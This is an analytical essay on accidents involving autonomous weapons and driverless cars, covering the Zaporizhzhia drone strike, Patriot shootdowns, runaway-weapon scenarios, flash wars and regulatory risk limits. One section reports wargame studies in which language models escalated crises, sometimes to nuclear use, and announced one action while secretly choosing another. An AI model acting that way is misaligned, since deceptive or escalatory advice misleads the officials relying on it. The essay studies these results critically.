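| A Russian drone killed three civilians | The damage at the site and the identified victims | Very sure |
| Nobody was steering the drone | No antenna for reaching an operator, and no radio signals from the group | Fairly sure |
| Its software chose the final target | Code and images that Ukrainian specialists say they read from its computer | Plausible, but it depends on one side's analysis |
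| It chose the propane tanks | The kinds of object in the code, and the drone's dive towards the station | Probable |
| Its choice of target caused the deaths | None, since it hit something else | Unknown |

The missing antenna does not by itself establish that the drone chose its own targets. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without one could be following a route programmed in advance. It could also be steered through a fibre-optic cable, which Russia uses widely, although the published accounts mention no cable at the site. The main evidence for autonomous targeting is therefore what specialists found in the drone's computer, which the Russians had not encrypted. The specialists say the code showed what the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. According to ČT24, the Czech public news channel, this included civilian objects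 such as fuel tanks and petrol stations.

Outsiders have seen only part of this evidence. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had not exploded, each containing a small commercial computer, and Nvidia identified its product from a photograph. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. ČT24 says that this drone survived in unexpectedly good condition, which is hard to reconcile with the explosion. ČT24 may have confused it with one of the unexploded drones.

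*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, said that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind if the findings hold up. Her caution is right, but an independent laboratory could settle much of the question by examining a copy of the computer's contents.

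It is also unclear how much autonomy contributed to the miss. The drone hit a building on its way down. It might have hit the same wall if a human had selected the propane tank and software had steered only the last few seconds, an arrangement both armies now use routinely. A pilot watching the video might have pulled up, or might have lost the signal to jamming. The best guess is that the drone selected the kind of object its users wanted to destroy and then flew badly.

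### Accident, unlawful attack or both?

The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A petrol station can be a lawful target if an army fuels its vehicles there. The published accounts don't mention such use in Zaporizhzhia, and local services told reporters that the Russian drones had been targeting petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military targets. If the station was civilian, the attack was unlawful from the moment the operators launched the drone, and would have been just as unlawful if the drone had hit the tanks.

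The drone seems to have hit the wall by accident, and an engineer who wants to know why it missed should investigate the miss as an accident. But anyone who tries to blow up propane tanks in a city can expect to kill people nearby, so the deaths were hardly accidental. The strike was therefore probably both an unlawful attack and an accident, and the miss probably affected who died more than whether civilians were in danger. Its severity was level 3, with a potential severity of level 4 if the tanks had exploded at a busy hour.

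Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that autonomy makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim" and international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. His argument is strong for a weapon that searches a large area for hours and then kills someone nobody could have expected to be there. It is weaker in this case, because nobody excuses gunners who shell a town for not choosing their victims. The operators here chose a petrol station in a city, which is specific enough that they can be asked to explain the choice.

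Proving what the users knew is harder. The drone's computer might show what the software looked for, but not what the users had been told about the station. If they believed that soldiers were refuelling there, a court would have to judge how well they had checked and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

### Who was in charge, and how much they trusted the machine

In every shootdown described here, people were nominally in charge. Captain Rogers gave the order to fire the missiles that hit the airliner, and the Patriot crew decided to fire at the Tornado. Before the F/A-18 was shot down over Iraq, an officer had the authority to keep the launchers on standby. A rule that a human must approve each attack would have prevented at most one of these accidents, and only if the human had spotted the mistake.

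The people deciding whether to fire lacked time and a second source of information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and no link to headquarters. Rogers had a few minutes, during a gun battle, on a ship turning so hard that it heeled over. Both had the authority to hold fire, but neither could quickly check whether doing so was safe.

Excessive trust in automation was a large part of the Patriot accidents. The Pentagon task force found that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". That might seem reasonable for software that is nearly always right, but a small calculation shows the danger. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Suppose that the software would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties:

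false alarms = 41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1

share of alarms that are false = 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

An operator who fired whenever this software raised an alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time, even though the software handles 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The error rate is invented, but the same problem applies to any weapon that monitors airspace where most aircraft are friendly. Operators need to know how often alarms are false where they are working, and they can't learn this from the software's overall accuracy.

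The *Vincennes* is a poor example of the same problem, although writers often use it as one. If the crew misread the altitude, they should have trusted Aegis more, because its data were right. If Dotterway's reconstruction is correct, they trusted it too much, but only in assuming that a track number still belonged to the same aircraft. Telling operators to be sceptical would not have helped much in either case, but a clear display and an alert when the track number changed might have.

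Switching off Patriot's automation would not solve the problem either. A crew that faces a dozen incoming missiles may have only seconds for each, which is why the Army wanted an automatic mode. The trouble was that crews used a system built for heavy missile attacks when almost everything in their airspace was friendly. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for decades, has criticised designers for leaving operators to handle the situations the software can't. Those situations are rare, so operators get little practice with them, much like the employee who was supposed to watch the road in Uber's test car.

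In Zaporizhzhia, the operators controlled the weapon only until take-off. They sent it into a city with no means of correcting it, and therefore chose to rely on the software for everything that might happen during the flight. The same would be true of Bakhmut if that account is correct.

### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate because its crash counts and miles driven are public. Armed forces rarely publish the equivalent numbers for a weapon, because this information would help an enemy.

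Records of the Patriot's 2003 accidents are unusually good, but they give very different rates depending on what is counted. *Machine Failing* puts the three incidents at 25% of the Patriot's 12 engagements. The Patriot did not fire in the F-16 incident, so if only launches count, two of 11 were at friendly aircraft, or 18%. With so few launches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Measured against the coalition's flights, the rate was about one aircraft shot down per 20,000 sorties. The launch rate helps a commander judge whether a Patriot that fires has the right target, and the sortie rate helps a pilot judge the risk of flying past one. Neither rate is strong evidence about today's version, which has different software.

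The count of accidents is also unreliable, because the armed forces investigate themselves. Crowe first told the public that the Iranian airliner was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 mph. The investigation later found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe then reviewed the investigation. His conclusions may still be correct, but an aviation authority would not normally let someone review an investigation that had contradicted their own account.

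Official inquiries can also miss whole categories of causes. The 153-page *Vincennes* report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that military boards usually consist of officers who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials, so they tend not to examine the design process. A researcher who relied on such reports would conclude that crews cause nearly all accidents.

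Accidents with autonomous weapons will leave fewer records. A drone with no link to its operator sends back no video, and Small Wars Journal warns that there may be no operator's log either. Ukraine could study the Russian drones because they came down in a city it controls and their computers were not encrypted. Both circumstances were partly luck, and Russia could easily encrypt the computers. If a similar drone hits the wrong trench, any evidence it leaves may never be examined.

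The figures governments release are mostly about success. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It didn't say how many strikes hit the wrong object, so we can't tell whether the accident rate rose or fell. Ukraine is also testing weapons in Crimea that select their own targets, and nobody has reported a death from these tests. That is weak evidence of safety, because Russia occupies Crimea and few independent investigators can reach it.

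## Whether autonomous weapons could cause destruction that nobody can stop

Most of the weapon accidents on record ended quickly, because a crew stopped firing or because the weapon had only one warhead. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) considers what could happen without those limits. In its extreme case, a faulty weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets over a wide area until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type fail in the same way. Scharre expects the attacks to end eventually, so the severity depends on how much damage they do first. On the working scale, such an accident would be level 5 if it killed at least ten people and continued after somebody tried to stop it.

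### The argument and its premises

The argument is mostly Scharre's, and it depends on five premises:

1. Some faults survive testing.
2. A faulty weapon can go on attacking.
3. People cannot intervene in time.
4. Many weapons share the fault or react to one another.
5. The weapons carry enough force for mass killing.

**Some faults survive testing.** Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lowest rate it would contain about 2,000 errors. Most errors are harmless, but some cause failures only in circumstances that nobody tested. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computers shut down. Machine learning makes testing even harder, because engineers cannot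 formally prove how a trained system will behave, as UNIDIR noted in 2016.

The NSCAI, a national commission that advised the US government on artificial intelligence, was more confident, concluding that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that American autonomous weapons are safe and reliable. NASA's engineers eliminated all known errors from the space shuttle's 500,000 lines of code, which supports the idea that enough care works. But Scharre thinks their method takes too much labour for programs with millions of lines. The commission also found little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures. This matters because the premise requires only one army to miss one serious fault.

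**A faulty weapon can keep attacking the wrong targets.** Scharre compares weapons that home in on radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. Harpy, an Israeli drone, can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target because it attacks by crashing. A reusable drone with several missiles, which was hypothetical when he wrote, might search for 8 to 24 hours and attack one wrong target after another.

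Many of the autonomous weapons now in use, like Harpy and the drone in Zaporizhzhia, destroy themselves in their first attack. That is a good reason not to fear a single drone, but it doesn't apply to anti-aircraft guns, missile launchers or a hundred single-use drones launched together.

**People cannot intervene in time.** An operator can't stop a weapon that is out of radio contact, and may be too slow to stop one that fires many times a minute. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid both situations, because a weapon out of control may attack their own troops. By 2016 at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire by themselves under supervision, but these were on crewed ships, vehicles and bases, where somebody could physically disable them. A person can also intervene at the last moment. In 1999 an American airman guiding a missile towards a suspected radar in Serbia recognised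 the outline of a church and, with three seconds left, steered the missile into an empty field.

But UNIDIR points out that a commander planning a surprise attack may prefer radio silence to the ability to shut a weapon down. Jamming forces a similar choice about what a weapon should do once it loses contact. Scharre calls a weapon "fail-safe" if it then attacks only targets that people have already approved, and "fail-deadly" if it goes on to find new ones. The users of the Zaporizhzhia drone had apparently given up control before take-off. The objection is therefore strong for a ship's guns but much weaker for cheap drones on a front where radio signals are jammed.

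**Many weapons share the same fault.** Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas identical copies of a program may well do so. As with robotaxis, though, a shared fault causes many failures at once only if the same thing triggers it in many machines, and drones over different villages receive different images. Such triggers can arise in war. If an ally joined the fighting with a type of lorry that the software had never been trained on, every drone on that front might classify it as an enemy launcher on the same morning.

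**The weapons carry enough force.** One gun killed nine soldiers at Lohatlha, so killing ten people doesn't take a very powerful weapon. Many autonomous weapons attack radars, boats or incoming missiles. Something mistaken for one of these targets may have few people in it, but it could also be an airliner. The premise is easy to accept for level 5, but much harder to accept for the millions of deaths that some writers discuss.

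All five premises have to hold for the same weapons at the same time. They could all hold for a fleet of reusable armed drones that run the same software, search for people or vehicles, and have no radio link. Nobody has publicly documented such a fleet in regular service. But its parts are familiar, so whether anyone builds one depends more on what armies choose to buy than on new inventions.

### How many attacks happen before the stop

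Scharre calls the harm that a weapon could do before somebody corrects it its "damage potential". A simple formula for the number of attacks captures most of the factors he lists:

attacks per weapon = attacks per minute × minutes until stopped, or the munitions it carries if that is fewer

total attacks = attacks per weapon × number of weapons with the fault

Suppose a faulty drone carries four munitions and attacks twice a minute, and its operators need three minutes to stop it. It has time for six attacks but runs out of munitions after four. If the same fault shows up in a hundred such drones at once, they make 400 attacks.

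| Change to the design or its use | Attacks per weapon | Weapons | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Operators stop it after 2 minutes | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Operators stop it after 1 minute | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| One attack a minute | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Two munitions each | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Only ten drones in the air | 4 | 10 | 40 |

Cutting the delay in stopping the drones from three minutes to two prevents no damage here, because they run out of munitions after two minutes. Limiting the number of drones in the air has the largest effect in the table, but only if the commander checks what the first ten have hit before launching another ten.

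The delay is the time it takes somebody to notice that the drones are attacking the wrong things, decide to stop them and get the command through. If noticing takes two minutes, all 400 attacks are over before anyone tries to stop them, so the accident is at level 4 however many hundreds of people die. If each drone carried ten munitions, they would make another 200 attacks in the minute after the first stop command, and the accident could reach level 5.

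In the model, every drone finds something to attack, so the total is an upper limit on the number of attacks. It counts attacks, not deaths. If one attack in ten kills one person, 400 attacks would kill 40 people.

### When machines answer each other

Two opposing forces could cause mass killing without any fault of this kind. For example, two navies might deploy drone boats that fire back when fired upon and call nearby boats to help. If one boat mistook a wave for an attack and shot at an enemy boat, the fighting could spread even though every other boat responded correctly.

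Whether the fight grows depends on how many further attacks each attack provokes. As an invented example, suppose each round takes five seconds. If each attack provokes 1.5 more on average, there are about 130 attacks in the twelfth round, one minute after the first shot. If the average is 0.8, the exchange ends after about five attacks. Rules of engagement can therefore determine whether the fight grows. The average stays at or below one if a boat may fire back only once, and only at its attacker, but it can rise above one if the boat calls in its neighbours.

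Stopping such a fight is harder than stopping one's own faulty drones. An admiral who switches off his fleet leaves it under fire unless the other side switches off its own at the same moment, and a minute isn't long enough to reach the other admiral and persuade him. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese writers have called the point at which combat becomes too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity", and some American writers use the word "hyperwar". CNAS warns that leaders could lose control of escalation and find it harder to end the war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a similar fear of "flash wars".

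That name comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones US share index fell nearly 10% within minutes. According to the regulators' report, which Scharre summarises, a trading program took 20 minutes to make a large sale that would normally have taken several hours, and other fast programs then reacted to the sale and to one another. Researchers have disputed that account, and in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. In most explanations, trading programs still made the fall worse by reacting to each other.

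Scharre himself points out that the analogy is limited, because stock exchanges have regulators but nobody has the authority to halt a war. The regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and more than 1,000 of these tripped on one day in August 2015. Deaths in a war are also permanent, whereas share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon.

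The analogy exaggerates the danger in other ways. A program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, but a missile takes time to fly and a boat has to come within range. Trading programs also interact in the same market all day, whereas most armed machines never encounter an enemy machine. A flash war would therefore probably start more slowly than a flash crash but be much harder to end.

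### Wargames and simulated crises

Nobody has seen a flash war, so researchers have tried to simulate parts of one. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame of a conventional conflict in which human players commanded both autonomous systems and crewed forces. The players chose how much autonomy their machines had and used those settings to signal resolve. The speed of the machines then led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than autonomous systems do.

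Using autonomy as a signal is worrying because an opponent can't see a software setting. The opponent learns about it from a press release, which they may not believe, or from the machine's first shot. But this was a single wargame in a report that RAND calls exploratory. It shows how escalation might happen but doesn't measure how often it would, and its result depends on how the designers assumed autonomous systems would behave.

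More recent experiments put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the place of national leaders. Defence ministries are exploring the use of such models as advisers in a crisis, though the models don't fire weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models played countries in a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of the crisis. Models differed greatly in other tests, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalating far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

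Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other or against copies of themselves. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced the choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the model whose choice had been replaced knew about the accident, so its opponent had to guess whether the action was deliberate.

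In these crisis games, no model ever gave way or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one. Testing these models only in crises without a deadline would therefore have given a misleading picture of how they behave.

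Drawing conclusions about real crises from 21 games is risky. Every game had a winner, which may have discouraged concessions, and no people played the same games for comparison. Payne does cite a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also notes that the models were highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. A model that escalates in a game might advise caution if an officer worded the question differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of decisions, including arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Such tests are a useful addition because restraint is a more natural choice in them than in a contest.

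Neither the wargame nor the simulations tested a real weapon. They are decent evidence that adding fast machines or language models won't automatically calm a crisis, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a flash war is.

### What the sceptics get right

The strongest reason to doubt that autonomous weapons could cause endless destruction is that drones run out of munitions and fuel, usually within hours, and somebody has to reload them. This limits the damage from any one launch, but the limit grows with the number of weapons, and in a war people keep launching more. A weapon that waits in one place also needs very little energy. Landmines are crude devices triggered by a victim's step, and they still kill people decades after armies laid them. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher, with a related worry about "accidental mining", in which a drone stops obeying commands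 but remains armed, so nobody can safely enter the area.

People also make terrible mistakes without autonomous weapons. Officers on the *Vincennes* decided to fire at an airliner, and human leaders have escalated every war so far. Johnson, a researcher on nuclear strategy, argues that AI advisers would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they would replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. This overestimates human leaders, who don't reliably show any of these in a crisis. A fairer comparison would be between a particular machine and the crew it would replace, at the same task and under the same time pressure.

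Machines will do some tasks better than people. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, automatically marks a zone around each friendly aircraft where it must not fire. Scharre thinks it can do this more precisely and reliably than people could. An operator still has to approve each target, so the software and the human check different things. This is probably the best arrangement when the operator has a few seconds to decide.

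Machines can also make restraint easier, because nobody dies when one is lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if the aircraft had carried a crew. But he could call off the strike only because the decision was still his, and a drone programmed to return fire would have done so without his approval.

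Given these replies, unlimited destruction by drones is very unlikely. The replies do less to rule out an accident that kills fifty or five hundred people. That could happen before the fuel runs out, and many identical weapons could make the same mistake even if their average error rate is lower.

### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often describe large swarms of armed drones as weapons of mass destruction. In 1948 a UN commission applied that term to nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and to any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. The dispute over whether swarms qualify is therefore mostly about how many people a swarm could kill.

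*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports an estimate by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against these weapons. If small killer drones cost $100 each, half of them succeed and delivery doubles the cost, an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, less than the roughly $48.5 million cost of an American Minuteman III nuclear missile with its three warheads. But the estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. If each drone costs $400, only one in ten succeeds and delivery still doubles the cost, the same attack requires a million drones and costs $800 million.

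Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms could kill a million people in the near future. Their stronger reasons are that an attacker would have to get an enormous number of drones within range of a city and past its defences, and that states that want to kill on that scale already have nuclear weapons. They also argued that too few drones would be produced, based on a 2019 forecast that armed forces worldwide would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that argument obsolete. Ukraine alone reported making more than two million drones in 2024, mostly small ones.

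The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thinks that a drone swarm could be as deadly as the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people. If he is right, a swarm of that size and purpose should count as a weapon of mass destruction, but most swarms should not. In one American test, 103 small Perdix drones flew in formation and made decisions together, but they had nothing like the destructive power of a nuclear bomb. The label should depend on how many people a swarm is equipped to kill, because "swarm" means only that the drones coordinate.

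The label matters less for accidents than it seems to. A hundred thousand drones in a warehouse can't attack a city by mistake, because somebody has to charge, load and launch them first. In a more plausible accident, users launch a smaller group on a real mission and it attacks the wrong village. That could reach level 5 with far less destruction than at Hiroshima.

### What a link to nuclear forces would add

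The limit on munitions gives no protection with nuclear weapons, since a single warhead can kill hundreds of thousands of people. Some scientists estimate that smoke from 100 nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas would damage harvests around the world and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Others dispute the climate models behind this estimate. Maas and colleagues conclude that AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through swarms.

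The most direct route to such destruction would be a machine that can order a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Perimeter. Once officers switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles almost automatically, with a few people still involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Few governments seem interested in automating the launch decision today, and senior American officials have said that a human will always be part of it.

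A weapon's delivery vehicle can be autonomous even if humans decide when to launch it. A separate RAND paper (2020) describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km/h, evade anti-submarine defences by itself and attack the American coast. At that speed, a 6,000 km journey would take two and a half days. Because communication under water is difficult, the two governments might agree a ceasefire on the first day and still be unable to call the drone back.

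Automation in warning systems is a less obvious danger, but probably a more likely one. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. If software analyses the warning and leaders have only minutes to respond, the person making the final decision may have no independent way to check the warning. Maas and colleagues add that leaders may rush because they believe the other side's AI is faster, even if it isn't.

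### No level 5 accident on record

No autonomous weapon is known to have caused a level 5 accident. The gun at Lohatlha came closest, one death short of the threshold, if the early reports are true. Dozens of countries have kept supervised defensive weapons on ships and bases for years without an accident of this kind. This is decent evidence that an off switch within a crew's reach helps contain failures.

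The record is much weaker evidence about weapons that nobody can reach. By the rule of three, 3,000 missions without a level 5 accident would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 1,000 missions. No army has published how many missions its fully autonomous weapons have flown, and a drone without a camera or radio link may leave no record of its mistakes. Many fully autonomous weapons could make only one attack each, so even a long record of their missions would be weak evidence about drones that can make ten attacks.

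## How much risk is tolerable at each level

A risk is tolerable if a society or authority accepts it in return for the benefits of an activity. No driverless car or weapon can be perfectly safe, so someone has to decide how many accidents of each severity to accept. Regulators have developed several criteria for this, and the same machine can pass one and fail another.

### As low as reasonably practicable

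*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. A risk is unacceptable, except for exceptional reasons, if the chance of death is above about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable. In between, it is tolerable only if the operator makes it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

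To apply this, the operator needs to put a dollar value on preventing a death. DNV GL, a company that certifies ships, compared the values used in various industries and found about $9.1 million for American roads and $2.8 million for British ones, in 2012 dollars. Suppose a better sensor costs $500 per car, and fitting it to 4,000 robotaxis would prevent half a death on average over its working life. That is $2 million, or $4 million per death prevented. The company should clearly fit the sensor if it uses the American figure. If it uses the British figure, the sensor costs about 40% more than it is worth, but that is hardly a gross disproportion, so a British regulator would probably want it fitted too.

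In this calculation ten deaths count ten times as much as one, but HSE also gives some extra weight to deaths that happen together. The guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says that the judgement of what is grossly disproportionate should reflect the possibility of many people "being killed in one go". For large industrial sites, HSE has a separate limit, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after some improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different kinds of risk.

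### At least as safe as what it replaces

French railways have used a simpler rule, known as GAME, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Whether a system passes therefore depends on which existing system it is compared with. A robotaxi that is exactly as safe as a human-driven car passes if its passengers would otherwise have driven. But Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is far safer than cars, so the same robotaxi would increase deaths if it drew its passengers from buses.

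The rule also leaves open what should happen as a fleet grows. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a university textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. On average, 1,000 of these cars would cause one death a century and 10 million would cause 100 deaths a year, though each car is equally dangerous in both cases. European railways in effect hold the risk to each passenger steady and let total deaths rise with traffic. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, aims to keep the total number of accidents from rising, so the risk per flight has to fall as flights increase. A robotaxi company that doubled its fleet would have to halve its accident rate under Eurocontrol's approach, but could keep the same rate under the railways' approach.

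Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues assume in *A methodology to define risk matrices* that a crewless barge should be at least as safe as a crewed one. They note that the UN's maritime agency recommends limits ten times stricter for novel designs. The stricter limit is easier to defend for a machine with no track record, because its estimated risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

An overall comparison can also hide a change in severity. By this rule, a new system that prevents ten accidents with one death each but adds one with ten deaths is as safe as the old one. Someone who cares about the difference needs a separate limit for large accidents.

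### Fixed rates in aviation

Aviation regulators set such limits in advance. The more severe the worst effect of a failure, the rarer the failure has to be:

| Class of failure | Highest tolerated rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| No safety effect | No limit |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the billion comes from. The aim is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 different failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the total:

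1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

A large fleet can have fatal accidents even if the limit for each type of failure is one in a billion per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year and all 100 types of failure occur at exactly that rate, the fleet would have a fatal accident about once every three years on average.

The rates also depend on engineers classifying each failure correctly. Boeing's engineers rated a failure of MCAS, the function behind the 737 MAX crashes, as only "major", and a major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, gives some protection against such errors. It states that one safeguard, such as a backup system, is seldom adequate alone and that designers are expected to combine them.

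The scale stops at "catastrophic", so it doesn't distinguish a small aircraft from a large one. The European regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion rate to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas. An air taxi with four people on board would then have to meet the same rate as an airliner with 300.

Aviation's overall target of one fatal accident per 10 million hours is a sensible ambition for driverless cars. American drivers cause roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one per 2.7 million hours at an average of 30 mph, so a driverless car that met the target would be nearly four times as safe. Dividing the target among 100 failures, however, would not work for cars, because their dangerous mistakes are mostly misjudgements of traffic and nobody has a complete list of them.

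### Limits that fall as the death toll rises

An F–N curve shows how often accidents of different sizes happen. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. Both axes go up in powers of ten. Regulators draw a limit line on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it. The usual formula for the line is:

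F(N) = C / N^α

C is the tolerated frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α sets how steeply the line falls. On the graph, the slope is −α. If C is once in 100 years, the limits are:

| Deaths in one accident | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| At least 10 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| At least 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in a million years |

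Suppose engineers estimate that a fleet of driverless coaches will have an accident with one death once in 200 years, one with 20 deaths once in 5,000 years, and one with 200 deaths once in 100,000 years. The fleet passes comfortably if the line has a slope of −1, which allows accidents with 20 or more deaths once in 2,000 years. With a slope of −2, the line allows them only once in 40,000 years, and the fleet fails because its estimated rate is eight times the allowed rate. For accidents with 200 deaths, it is 40 times the allowed rate.

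TU Delft calls a slope of −1 "risk neutral". In the example, this slope allows about two deaths a century in total from accidents at level 3 of the working scale (one to nine deaths), and about two from accidents with 10 to 99 deaths. A slope of −2 allows only about 0.2 deaths a century from the larger accidents.

The same idea can extend down to level 2. Bolbot and colleagues follow maritime guidance in treating one death as equal to ten severe injuries or a hundred minor ones. An authority that tolerates one death in 100 years would then tolerate a severe injury every ten years and a minor one every year.

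An F–N limit makes sense only for a whole fleet. If a company drew a separate curve for each of its cars, every car could pass even though a fault they share might kill dozens of people in one day. HSE avoids the equivalent mistake by assessing together all the chemical units a company runs on one site.

### Is one accident with a hundred deaths worse than a hundred accidents?

The usual argument for the steeper slope is that people dread large accidents more. A thousand deaths in one explosion can shock a country in a way that a thousand separate road deaths do not. There are also practical reasons, since one large accident can fill every hospital in a city and may destroy a whole village or family, leaving nobody to look after the survivors.

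The objection is that each victim loses just as much whether they die alone or with 99 others. A regulator who gives extra weight to large accidents will sometimes let more people die. Suppose a company can afford only one of two repairs. The first would prevent five single-death accidents per century. The second would prevent an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years, an average of one death per century. A slope of −2 could lead the company to choose the second repair, which would save four fewer lives per century on average.

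DNV GL gives some evidence for the objection. When asked directly in surveys that removed other differences, such as who was to blame and whether the victims had any control, people did not support giving more weight to rare accidents with many deaths. This suggests that people are often angry about large accidents because somebody was careless, and that the number of deaths matters less than it seems to.

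Governments haven't settled the question. The Dutch limit for an industrial site is 1/1,000 per year divided by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills at least 50 people may happen at most once in 2.5 million years. HSE's limit allows such accidents 500 times as often. This slightly overstates the difference, because Dutch authorities may exceed their limit if they give reasons, while HSE expects companies to do better than its limit wherever practicable. Dutch policy is also inconsistent. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Dutch safety policy, the country's cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally.

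The Dutch authorities also applied their industrial limit to Schiphol airport, which far exceeded it. DNV GL concludes that the limit was unsuitable for an airport, whose benefits are different, and that the result didn't show the airport to be unacceptable. That is probably right, but a limit does little to control risk if officials drop it whenever a valuable activity exceeds it.

For autonomous machines, a slope of −1 is the better starting point because it treats every life equally. The best reason for being stricter about large accidents is that estimates of them are unreliable. An engineer who thinks a shared fault will kill 100 people once in 10,000 years could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and years of accident-free driving would not reveal the mistake. This uncertainty justifies extra caution, but the caution should shrink as the evidence improves.

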